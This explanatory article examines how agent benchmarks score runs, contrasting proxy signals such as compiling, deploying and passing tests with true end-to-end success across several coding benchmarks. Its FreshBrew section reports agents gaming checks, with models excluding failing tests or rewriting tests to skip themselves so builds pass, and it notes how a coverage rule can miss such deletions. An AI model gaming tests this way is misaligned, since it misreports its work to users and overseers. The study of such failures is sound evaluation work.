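# Intermediate signals and end-to-end success in the evaluation of AI agents

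## What does an agent benchmark's score record?

An AI agent is a language model placed in software that lets it act repeatedly. It runs commands, calls other programs or clicks on a screen, then reads the result and chooses its next step. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which the model observes its environment, plans, calls tools, updates a memory and verifies what happened. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, the memory and the standing instructions, is called the scaffold. Agents repair code, handle customer requests and operate desktop programs.

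An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for deciding which runs count as successes. The main score is usually a percentage. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that this score reflects both the model and its scaffold, so the same model can score differently in different software.

The percentage also depends on what the rule measures. People want end-to-end success from an agent, which means that the requested result exists when the run ends, it meets every requirement, and the agent has damaged nothing it should have left alone. Checking all of this can be laborious, so many benchmarks score a proxy signal, something easier to observe, such as a project that compiles or a well-formed call to a software service. A proxy signal can be present when the job is not done, and the more often that happens, the less anyone can rely on the percentage.

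### One run, from request to score

Suppose a customer of an online shop has bought a lamp and a rug and wants a refund for the lamp. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a sandbox for testing agents on business tasks like this one. Each task has a starting state of the company's records, a goal, a set of tools, a simulated customer and a list of checks that the agent never sees.

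The sandbox first resets the shop's records so that earlier attempts cannot affect this one. The simulated customer, played by a language model, makes an opening request and gives further details only when the agent asks. The agent looks up the order, finds the lamp and the rug on it, and reads the shop's refund policy. After getting the customer's confirmation, it calls the refund tool with an order number and an item number, then writes a closing message. The trajectory is the full record of messages, actions and the results of those actions. The final state is the condition of the shop's records when the run ends.

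Next comes the grader, which is whatever decides whether the run passes: a program, a person, or another language model (a model judge). ThinkingBox relies mainly on programs. They extract what changed between the starting state and the final state and run the task's checks on it. Here the checks might be that a refund exists for the lamp, that the rug is still on the order, and that no other customer's record has changed. An alteration that the task did not call for, such as a refund on someone else's order, is a collateral change. Each check returns 1 or 0, and the verdict V is the product of them all:

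V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

One failed check therefore fails the run, a rule called strict success. A benchmark that reported the average share of checks passed would give partial credit for the same run, and its score would be at least as high.

The wording of the agent's closing message does not affect the verdict in 477 of the 507 tasks that Li and colleagues built on ThinkingBox. Anthropic explains why with the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript may end with the agent saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. The benchmark repeats the procedure for all its tasks, and the score is the share of runs that pass. This share is usually called pass@1 when it estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

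### Five things a grader can observe

An agent's run produces several kinds of evidence, and benchmarks differ in which kind they collect. The scale below ranks them from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What the grader observes | In the refund | In a software project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent issued an action | The text of the refund call matches the expected text | The agent wrote the expected build command |
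| 2 | The system accepted it | The call returned without an error | The build completed |
| 3 | The product runs | (nothing to start up) | The application starts |
| 4 | The required behaviour or final state is present | The lamp's refund is in the records and nothing else has changed | The application does what the specification requires |
| 5 | The person who asked accepts the work | The customer considers the matter settled | The client takes delivery |

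At level 1, nothing has to happen outside the agent's own output. Much of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a common test of how well models call software functions, works this way. *Notation Matters* (2026) describes how a program parses the predicted call into a tree of its parts and compares that tree with a reference. *The Breeze 2 Herd of Models* (2025) lists both this method and a second one, which provides level 2 evidence by executing the call and comparing the result with the expected one.

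For agents that operate screens, level 1 evaluation uses a reference trajectory, which is one recorded correct sequence of actions with a screenshot for each step. In the offline evaluation described in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026), the model receives the history up to a given step and predicts the next action, and a program compares the prediction with the recorded action. This evaluation produces, among other figures, a "success rate" for whole episodes, although the agent never operates a live phone. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) contrasts such offline scoring with OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where a working desktop or phone responds to the agent's actions.

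A level 2 grader needs a system that can reject an agent's action. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) defines a "tool use success rate" that gives a call 1 if the named tool exists and execution succeeds, and 0 otherwise. In the shop, a call that refunded the rug would score 1, and so would a call that refunded the lamp. One of the two measures in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) counts a code repository as built if the test runner can import and list the project's tests, whether or not any of them pass. The other measure runs the tests. Some level 2 checks are stricter than others. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) requires particular named program files to exist after a build, because the older practice of accepting any program file is unreliable. A failed build can leave intermediate files behind, and a bundled component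 may build while the main project does not.

Level 3 has a published counterpart in *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a system that sets up software projects automatically. The paper grades each project on three steps: its dependencies install, its test commands execute, and its main program or an integration test executes. The formal rule counts a step as reached once any one of the step's commands exits with the return code for success. A main program that passes under this rule has finished without reporting an error, but its output may still be wrong.

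Most of the well-known agent benchmarks sit at level 4, and Anthropic's guide describes how several of them check results. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a bug report from a public Python project, and a solution passes if the failing tests now pass and the existing ones still do. WebArena sets tasks on websites. When a task changes data, such as by placing an order, WebArena checks the site's own records, because a confirmation page can appear even if no order was placed. OSWorld inspects files, settings and database contents after a task on a desktop computer. The level depends on the kind of evidence rather than the amount, so a suite of three tests and a suite of three hundred both belong here.

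Level 5 requires a judgment from the person who requested the work, or from someone standing in for them. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses real freelance projects. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a deliverable could satisfy a checklist and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. End-to-end success, as defined above, is level 4 with every requirement checked, and level 5 adds the requirements that nobody managed to write down.

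### False passes and false fails

An imperfect grader can pass a run in which the agent did not do the task (a false pass) or fail a run in which it did (a false fail). ddkang's blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example of each. In a WebArena task about the duration of a route, the agent answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the benchmark marked this correct although the right answer was 63 minutes. In OSWorld, a grading script searched a web page for a label that the website had since removed, so it failed an agent whose actions were right.

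Four quantities connect these errors to the score. Let s be the true success rate and q the reported score. Let a be the false-pass rate among failures, meaning the share of failed runs that the grader passes, and let b be the false-fail rate among successes. Then

q = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

The first term counts the successes the grader recognises, and the second counts the failures it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for model judges from the law of total probability. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship and cites work by Rogan and Gladen from 1978. The equation applies to any grader that returns pass or fail, not just model judges.

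In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100 runs and completes the task in 40 of them. The grader wrongly passes 20% of the 60 failures (12 runs) and wrongly rejects 5% of the 40 successes (2 runs). The benchmark therefore reports a success rate of 38 + 12 = 50%, ten points too high. The 12 false passes are 20% of the failures, 24% of the runs that passed and 12% of all runs, so a false-pass figure is hard to interpret without its denominator.

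Now give the same grader a better agent that completes 80 of its 100 runs. The grader rejects 4 of the 80 and passes 4 of the other 20, and the benchmark reports 80%. The score is exactly right, although the grader got eight runs wrong. The comparison between the agents is off, however: the true gap is 40 points and the reported gap is 30. Rewriting the equation makes the reason visible:

q = a + s(1 − a − b)

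An agent that never succeeds still scores a, here 20%, and each percentage point of real success adds only 1 − a − b points, here 0.75. The score is therefore too high for agents whose real success rate s is below a/(a + b), here 80%, and too low for agents above it. Lee and colleagues work through an example with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, where this threshold is 75%.

The factor 1 − a − b is a fair summary of how well a grader separates good runs from bad. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests automatically written grading programs, uses essentially this number as its main metric. It adds the percentage of good cases passed to the percentage of bad cases failed and subtracts 100, so a program that passes everything scores zero.

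The comparison of the two agents above assumed the same a and b for both, but those rates depend on what the failures look like. If a stronger agent's failed runs are closer to being right, a grader may pass more of them. The false-pass rate then rises for the agents whose scores people are least inclined to doubt. Evaluators can estimate both rates from a sample of runs graded by hand and use them to correct q.

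### When success requires the proxy

Some proxy signals are conditions that every successful run must satisfy. For example, an application that does not compile cannot behave correctly. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for moving Java applications from one software framework to another, applies this rule in its scoring. Each attempt receives a 0 or 1 for compiling, a 0 or 1 for starting up, and the fraction of behavioural tests it passes. A 0 for compiling or starting up makes every later score 0 as well. The task counts as a success only when the application passes every test.

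In a nested arrangement of this kind, a score based on the proxy contains no false fails, so b = 0. The score is then the share of runs in which the proxy is present, P(proxy), and true success is P(proxy) × P(success given proxy). Subtracting one from the other gives the overstatement:

q − s = P(proxy) × (1 − P(success given proxy))

In a hypothetical set of 100 migrations, 80 compile, 50 of those start, and 10 of those pass every test, so the success rate is 10%. Counting compilations as successes would give 80%, an overstatement of 70 percentage points. Counting applications that start would give 50%, an overstatement of 40 points. The 30-point difference comes from the 30 applications that compiled but never started.

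A nested proxy puts an upper limit on the success rate, so a low score is more informative than a high one. If 5% of migrations compile, at most 5% can succeed, even without a behavioural test to confirm it, whereas if 95% compile, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

Reference trajectories do not nest in this way. The agent in the shop might find the order by the customer's email address, where the recording used the order number, and still refund the lamp correctly. A step-by-step comparison would mark the lookup wrong. Here b is above zero, and the score can be too high or too low. Anthropic often advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate.

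### Why evaluators use proxies, and what an easy benchmark is

Proxies are attractive mainly for practical reasons. Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, and human graders as the gold standard for quality but slow and expensive. *Notation Matters* gives similar reasons for BFCL's comparison of calls, which avoids the cost and variability of a model judge. Its evaluation also left out the BFCL categories that use real public services, because their responses change over time and a second run might not reproduce the first. A Remote Labor Index evaluator, by contrast, has to open and examine each project's files. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about its draft guidance, says that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources,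 but that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. Scoring individual steps also has other uses, such as diagnosis.

A benchmark score can be high because the tasks are easy or because the proxy for success is weak, and people sometimes confuse the two. If a benchmark reports 95% because its tasks are easy, the true success rate is about 95%. The score is accurate but no longer separates good agents from better ones, which Anthropic calls saturation. If the proxy is weak, the agent left work undone in many of the runs that passed. Reading a sample of passing runs usually shows which problem the benchmark has.

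An easy benchmark also needs a different remedy from a weak proxy. Harder tasks fix an easy benchmark, but a weak proxy needs a better grader, and harder tasks alone would make it overstate success even more. The invented grader, for example, passes 20% of failures and rejects 5% of successes. If harder tasks reduce the first agent's completed runs from 40 in 100 to 20, the grader passes 19 of the 20 successes and 16 of the 80 failures. The reported score is then 35%, and the overstatement grows from 10 points to 15.

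*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines two properties that a benchmark needs. Outcome validity means that a pass indicates a completed task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. A benchmark that checks a weak proxy for completion lacks outcome validity. An easy task can satisfy both conditions if it still requires the ability being measured. Some airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, don't require it. They are requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that returns an empty response passes them. The booking records are correct in these cases, so a stricter check of the records would not catch the problem. The task would have to require something that an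 agent cannot provide by doing nothing.

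## Does a successful build mean the software works?

A build turns a project's source code into something a computer can run. The build tool downloads the libraries the project depends on, and a compiler translates the source code, rejecting it if, for example, it calls a function that doesn't exist. The tool then packages the result into a file, called an artefact, that someone can install or launch. A completed build is good evidence that the required libraries exist and that names and types match across the code.

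The compiler does not run the program, so a successful build is very weak evidence about what the program will do. A shop application that refunds the wrong item compiles just as well as a correct one. Many business applications also use a framework, which is ready-made code for handling web requests, databases and similar tasks, and some frameworks connect the application's components only when it starts. If a component is missing, the build can still succeed and the application then crash at launch.

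Deployment means installing the built application where it will run and starting it. Evaluators usually do this in a container, an isolated environment that holds the program and everything it needs. A start without errors is evidence that the packaging and startup settings work and that the application can reach any database it needs at launch, but it doesn't show how the application responds when somebody uses it.

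### Java migrations that compile and then fail

ScarfBench, the Java migration benchmark discussed above, measures all three stages on the same tasks. Pavuluri and colleagues gave agents a working application written for one of three frameworks (Spring, Quarkus or Jakarta EE) and asked them to migrate it to another. Migrating each of the 34 applications in all six directions between frameworks gives 204 tasks. Twenty-nine "focused" applications each isolate a single concern, such as data storage, and the other five are "whole" applications, including a stock-trading site and a veterinary clinic system.

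Expert developers had already written every application in all three frameworks. They also wrote 1,331 tests that check web addresses, responses, screens and saved data, all of which can be observed from outside the application. An application entered the benchmark only after all three expert versions had compiled, started and passed its tests. The tasks are therefore possible, and the tests do not require one particular way of writing the code.

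Five agents attempted each task under two kinds of instruction. One was a single general prompt, and the other added "skills", a folder of guidance on moving between the two frameworks. Each cell below gives the percentage of migrations that compiled, the percentage that started, and the percentage of tests passed.

| Agent and model | Whole, skills | Whole, single prompt | Focused, skills | Focused, single prompt |
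|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 87 / 40 / 12 | 57 / 30 / 5 | 93 / 28 / 7 | 47 / 24 / 12 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 / 7 / 0 | 47 / 13 / 2 | 87 / 61 / 15 | 17 / 7 / 2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 27 / 10 / 2 | 40 / 17 / 2 | 79 / 52 / 14 | 27 / 10 / 3 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 57 / 7 / 0 | 33 / 0 / 0 | 72 / 52 / 14 | 21 / 10 / 6 |
| Qwen CLI, Qwen3.5-397B | 50 / 10 / 3 | 13 / 0 / 0 | 74 / 36 / 11 | 22 / 13 / 5 |

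The strongest agent on whole applications, Claude Code with skills, compiled 87% of them, started 40% and passed 12% of the tests. The 87% is doubtful, however. In the paper's breakdown by direction, Claude Code's six compile rates for whole applications average 63% and its rates for focused ones average 69%, compared with 87% and 93% in the main table. The deploy and test figures agree in both places. If the breakdown is right, the gap between compiling and passing tests on whole applications is about 50 points instead of 75, which is still most of the compile rate.

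The failure logs indicate what goes wrong between the stages. In one common pattern, the build produced one type of Java package but the launch command looked for another, so there was nothing to start. Other applications started but returned "not found" at addresses that the original had served. The most frequent configuration bug was a mismatch in the port, the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections. Many migrated applications listened on port 9080, carried over from the Jakarta EE server's settings, while the tests tried 8080.

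It is fair to fail an application that runs on the wrong port, since anyone who expects it on the right one can't use it, but the repair may take one line. ScarfBench scores how much of the application works on delivery, which can be very different from how much of the migration the agent got right. Gating widens this difference, since a nearly finished migration with one unavailable library scores zero at every stage. The failure analysis also set aside some successful runs that the testing software had marked as failed, so the scores may include a few false fails.

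### What the 12% counts

The last number in each cell is the test pass rate, which is the number of tests passed divided by the number expected, with zero for any application that never started. This is different from the share of migrations that worked. Suppose an agent migrates two applications with ten tests each. The test pass rate is 50% whether one application passes all ten tests and the other none, or each passes five, but the agent has finished one of its two tasks in the first case and neither in the second.

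ScarfBench is much closer to the second case. Five agents each attempted 204 tasks under each kind of instruction, making 1,020 attempts per kind. Only one migration in the whole study passed all its tests, so the strict success rate was at most about one in a thousand. The paper also states that 2% of migrations to Jakarta EE, 12% of those to Spring and 14% of those to Quarkus "pass behavioral tests". Since only one migration passed completely, these must also be percentages of tests rather than migrations.

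Claude Code's results also varied by migration direction. It passed 50% of the tests when moving whole applications from Spring to Quarkus, but between 0% and 9% in each of the other five directions. About two thirds of its 12% average comes from the Spring-to-Quarkus direction, which contains five applications.

### Choosing between agents by compile rate

Compile rates overstate how often the software works, but they would still show which agent or prompt is better if every score were inflated by a similar amount.

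On focused applications, the skills folders raised Gemini CLI's compile rate by 70 points and its deploy rate by 54, but its test pass rate by only 13. Claude Code's compile rate also rose, by 46 points in the main table or 22 in the breakdown, while its test pass rate fell from 12% to 7%. A developer choosing between Claude Code's two prompts by compile rate would have picked the one that passed fewer tests. Each agent attempted each task only once per prompt, so the five-point fall could be chance, but the results show no improvement in test pass rate to match the rise in compile rate.

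Deploy rate was a better guide to how the agents ranked. With skills, the five agents rank in the same order on focused applications by deploy rate as by tests passed. But deploy rate was a poor estimate of the share of tests an agent would pass. Gemini CLI started 61% of the applications and passed 15% of the tests.

These results date from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. Vals AI's *Code Migration* benchmark requires models to reproduce an existing program's behaviour in another language, such as from COBOL to Java. GPT-6 Astra scores 67.7% on it and Claude Opus 5 scores 57.5%. The tasks are too different to predict a ScarfBench score, but 12% shouldn't be treated as agents' current limit.

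Systems can also become so good at producing code that compiles that the compile rate no longer measures improvement. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2026) built ARC, which turns long requirements documents into software and writes tests for each part before writing its code. On 101 Android app tasks, every app compiled, but only 68.3% of the test cases passed.

### Multiplying the build rate by the test rate

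ScarfBench's test column combines applications that never started with applications that started but didn't work correctly, so a developer trying to improve an agent can't tell from it which problem is larger. In *ABC-Bench*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the two separately for backend services, the server-side programs behind websites and apps. They removed a piece from each of a set of working open-source services and asked agents to rewrite it. In 92 of the 224 tasks, the agent must also write the Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building the container. The benchmark software then builds and starts the service and sends it real web requests.

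For those 92 tasks, let N_total be the number of tasks, N_build the number in which the service was built and started, and N_pass the number that went on to pass every functional test. The two rates are

S₁ = N_build / N_total

S₂ = N_pass / N_build

As with the nested proxies described earlier, multiplying S₁ by S₂ gives the end-to-end success rate, N_pass / N_total, because N_build cancels. The two stages do not need to be independent, because S₂ counts only the services that started. If 72 of 92 services start and 57 of those pass, S₁ is 78%, S₂ is 79% and the end-to-end rate is 62%.

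Those invented counts are close to the real result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an S₁ of about 78% and an S₂ of about 80%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each had an S₂ above 80%, so they did at least as well as Claude once a service was running. But their S₁ was below 50%, so their end-to-end rate must also be below 50%. Claude therefore ranks well ahead by finished services, although it would rank level or behind by S₂ alone.

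Yang and colleagues conclude that environment setup is the main bottleneck and that it hides these models' coding ability. The first claim seems right for GPT-5 and DeepSeek. The second has a selection problem, because each model's S₂ covers a different set of tasks, those where that model managed to start the service. If GPT-5 started mostly the simpler services, its S₂ would overstate its coding ability. A fairer comparison of coding ability would give every model the same working environment. The scaffold also affects the score. Across all 224 tasks, GPT-5 scored about 50% in OpenHands, the scaffold used for the main results, and less than 20% in mini-SWE-agent.

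ABC-Bench also shows how little a successful build can require. To validate each task, Yang and colleagues deployed the service without the code the agent has to write and confirmed that the tests failed. In the 132 tasks where the environment came ready-made, an agent that wrote nothing would therefore normally leave a service that builds and starts.

### When the build is the task

Sometimes a build is all the user wants, for instance when a researcher needs to compile somebody else's old code. In *Build-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a build check is reliable in such cases. They drew 385 C and C++ projects at random from GitHub and kept the 148 that human experts could compile. For each one, the experts listed the program files that a proper build produces.

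The loose check, which requires only that some program file exists at the end, overstated success for every method where the paper reports it. GHCC, a tool that follows fixed rules, passed the loose check on 30.2% of the projects but produced all the expected files in only 10.1%. Zhang and colleagues' own agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a step that searches for build instructions, passed it on 85.2% and produced all the expected files in 67.6%. The agent was nearly three times as successful as GHCC by the loose check and nearly seven times as successful by the strict one.

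The loose check can also miss an improvement. When the researchers gave the o3-mini agent the correct build instructions instead of having it search for them, the share of projects with all the expected files rose from 63.1% to 68.2%, while the share it completed by the loose check went from 79.9% to 79.1%. The five-point rise may be chance variation, because three repeated runs with another model, GPT-4o, ranged from 45.6% to 58.8% on the same strict measure.

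An intermediate standard accepts a build if at least one expected file appears. The best agent scored 73.0% on it, so most of the overstatement came from builds that produced none of the expected files. Even the strict standard compares only file names, so a program with the right name could still crash when someone opens it.

### Passing builds with disabled tests

Many build tools run a project's tests as part of the build and report failure if any test fails. Developers call a build "green" when everything passes. A green build is much stronger evidence than compilation alone, but only if the tests are still there, because an agent can also turn a build green by deleting a failing test instead of repairing the code.

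*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark designed around this problem. It has 228 projects that build on Java 8 but fail to build on Java 17, and the agent has to make them work on Java 17. Because the builds fail at the start, an agent cannot pass by doing nothing, as it might on a benchmark whose tests cannot detect whether a migration occurred. A migration succeeds if the project compiles, the original tests pass, and line coverage (the share of the program's lines that run during the tests) falls by no more than five percentage points.

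If a program has 1,000 lines and its tests run 700 of them, coverage is 70%. Suppose an agent switches off some failing tests, and 80 of those lines were run only by the tests it switched off. Coverage drops to 62%, and the migration fails under the coverage rule. If only 20 lines had depended on those tests, coverage would be 68% and the migration would pass.

May and colleagues chose the five-point limit after examining 50 migration attempts by hand. Honest rewrites always lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points, and every drop of more than five points came from an agent gaming the check. The limit is deliberately cautious, so it misses the many gamed attempts that lowered coverage by less than five points.

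The Java 17 results show how many runs the rule caught. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of test-passing runs that failed on coverage.

| Method | Compiles | Tests pass | Coverage also kept | Test-passing runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 63.2% | 52.3% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 34.2% | 30.9% | 10% |
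| o3-mini | 52.2% | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.9% | 13.7% | 10.7% | 22% |
| OpenRewrite | 54.4% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

OpenRewrite is a conventional tool that applies fixed rewriting rules and does not look for ways to make the build pass. It lost no runs to the coverage rule, while the language models in the table lost between a tenth and a quarter of theirs.

Some rejected runs were attempts to cheat, while others were honest failures. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Flash edited the build settings to exclude two failing tests, and in another, GPT-4.1 rewrote a test so that it silently skipped itself on newer versions of Java. In a third, o3-mini fixed the compile errors but left an important component unable to load. The application caught and logged the resulting error, so the test passed, and the agent took the successful build as proof that the job was done. Only the fall in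 coverage revealed the fault. Because the rejection rates include some honest failures and omit some successful cheating, they only roughly indicate how often a successful build was misleading.

The rule may also miss some deletions. May and colleagues expect it to catch agents that delete a troublesome part of the program itself. But if the tool measures coverage over the remaining lines, it catches a deletion only when the deleted part was better tested than the rest. For example, removing a 200-line module with 140 covered lines from the program above leaves 560 of 800 lines covered, so coverage is still 70% even though a fifth of the program is gone.

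### Cloud infrastructure that deploys and is still wrong

Deployment is nearly the whole purpose of infrastructure code, whereas for most software it is an intermediate step. An engineer writes a template describing the servers, storage, networks and permissions an organisation needs, and a cloud provider creates them. A template with valid syntax can still fail to deploy, for example because it lists two resources in the wrong order or refers to a network that does not exist.

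Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, tested models on 153 such tasks for Amazon's cloud. Their software checked each template's formatting, used a standard tool to check it against Amazon's rules for templates, and then tried to deploy it. 42.7% of the syntactically correct templates failed to deploy, so a benchmark that checked only syntax would have passed them.

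Few benchmarks go as far as real deployment because failed deployments can be hard to clean up. Terraform, another widely used infrastructure language, can leave half-created resources that someone has to delete by hand, whereas Amazon's own format lets the evaluator delete everything in one operation. Terraform's plan step offers a partial check by previewing the changes without making them. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) counts failures at that step separately from basic validation failures and policy breaches. A plan can catch errors that a syntax check misses, but the provider may still reject the real request.

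Zhang, Pan and colleagues tested six models, which deployed between 20.8% and 30.2% of the templates on the first attempt. The researchers then fed each error message back to the model and let it try again. Within 25 rounds, every model deployed more than 90%, and the two best reached 98%. But only 25.2% of templates matched what the user had asked for, and 8.4% passed a security check.

The feedback loop explains much of this pattern. The models received an error whenever a template failed to deploy, and they kept revising until the errors stopped. They got no feedback when they created the wrong resources or left a database open to the public. A 98% deployment rate reached this way mostly shows that the models can fix deployment errors. Even if deployment predicted correctness on first attempts, we can't assume it still does after up to 25 rounds of feedback on deployment alone.

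The 25.2% is an imperfect measure of what users wanted. It comes from comparing the resources and settings in each template with those in a reference template, but there is often more than one reasonable way to build the same system, so some mismatches could be acceptable. The paper also reports that over 40% of templates met resource or attribute requirements and that compliance with security policies was over 70%. These higher figures appear to give credit for individual requirements rather than only for meeting all of them at once. For security at least, the stricter figure is more relevant, since one security gap can be enough to let an attacker in.

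## Does passing the tests mean the coding task is done?

A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The shop application that compiled but refunded the wrong item would fail a test that submits a refund request for the lamp and checks which item the shop refunded. Tests are therefore much stronger evidence than a successful build, but they cover only the cases someone thought to write down. In many coding benchmarks, that person was a developer checking one particular change, years before any agent attempted the task.

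### How SWE-bench grades a fix

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench and its successors. SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. A user describes a bug or a missing feature in an "issue". A developer then submits a "pull request", a proposed change that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Each SWE-bench task is an issue that was resolved this way. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests.

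*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the two groups of tests used to judge a patch. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and should still pass after the patch. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups.

The fail-to-pass tests prevent an agent from scoring by doing nothing. The pass-to-pass tests check whether a patch broke existing behavior, but the benchmark runs only the test files that the original pull request touched. A patch could therefore break a feature elsewhere in the project without affecting the score.

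SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged to be clear and fair. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of them. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A high score is evidence that an agent can make small, well-described fixes to popular Python code.

In some benchmarks, a "test" is something much weaker. In *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents add features to a large iPhone app, and the tests are programs that search the text of the patch for the expected kinds of edit. They never compile or start the app, so a patch could pass all of them and still fail to build. This puts the score at level 1 of the scale of evidence, below a build check. The best agents passed every test on 12% of the 50 tasks.

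### Patches that pass without fixing the issue

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified of a wrong patch that passes the tests. The task is to change the output format of Django's escape() function, which makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, urlize(), which processes web addresses in text, needs a matching change, but the developer's tests check only escape(). A patch that corrects only escape() passes every test, even though part of Django no longer works properly.

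Estimates of how often incorrect patches pass the tests vary. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. One manually examined 251 patches from an early agent and found that 12.75% of them were incorrect but passed the tests. The other looked at three systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that an average of 7.8% of the passing patches were incorrect.

Stronger tests give a higher figure. *SWE-ABS* (2026) presents a method that first generates tests for code the patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds tests to catch them. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted the published results for 39 agents and found that 2,682 of the 14,446 patches that passed the existing tests, or 18.6%, failed the stronger ones.

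Some of those patches are correct, however. SWE-ABS builds its tests from the developer's own fix, so a test may require details of that fix that the issue doesn't call for. Shen and colleagues rechecked a sample of 60 Django patches that had passed the original tests and failed the stronger ones. They reclassified eight as correct, seven of them because the failing test checked a detail such as the name of an internal function. They also reclassified three patches as wrong, which left 55 wrong ones. For 32 of the 55, a model that reviewed the issue text flagged the tested behaviour as possibly not required.

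That leaves 23 patches that are wrong on a plain reading of the issue. If the proportion were similar across the benchmark, about 7% or 8% of passing patches would be clearly wrong, close to the lower of the two earlier estimates. The sample is small and covers one project, so this figure is rough. It suggests that much of the gap between the estimates comes from different readings of what the issues asked for.

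Shen and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer could catch the rest, using three Claude 5.5 models that could read the code and run their own tests. At every setting, the reviewer accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong patches.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

On a real project, a person decides whether a patch is finished. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review agents' patches as they would ordinary pull requests. They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 written by the humans who originally fixed the issues. The reviewers did not know which were which, although they might have guessed or recognised some of the human ones.

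METR used the human patches to measure noise in the reviews. Maintainers had already merged all 47 into the real projects, yet the reviewers accepted only about 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about style and how much polish a change needs, so a patch can be good enough to merge and still get a request for changes. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 50%.

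In the notation used earlier, this correction treats the maintainer as a grader with a false-fail rate b of 0.32 and a false-pass rate a of zero, so q = 0.68s and s = q / 0.68. The correction is right only if maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch. Neither assumption is certain, but ignoring the noise would be worse because it would count every disagreement over style as a failure by the agent.

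On average, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the SWE-bench score after the adjustment and 34.9 points below it without the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models' patches passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, while the maintainers would have merged patches for about 23% of them, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests were unfit to merge.

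The reviewers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- The patch doesn't fix the issue, or the fix has bugs.
- The patch breaks other code.
- The code is of poor quality, for example because it is verbose or ignores the project's conventions.

Patches rejected for the first two reasons are clearly false passes. The third reason is more debatable, since the issue text rarely mentions conventions and a user who only wants the bug fixed may not care about them. All three reasons appeared among patches that had passed the tests, in proportions that varied by model. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

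METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The adjusted AI scores were still roughly half the SWE-bench scores, so maintainers rejecting nearly finished patches can't explain most of the gap.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of that spread may come from the reviewers' personal standards. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, though METR told them the patches had passed tests and asked them not to penalise agents for failing to write new tests.

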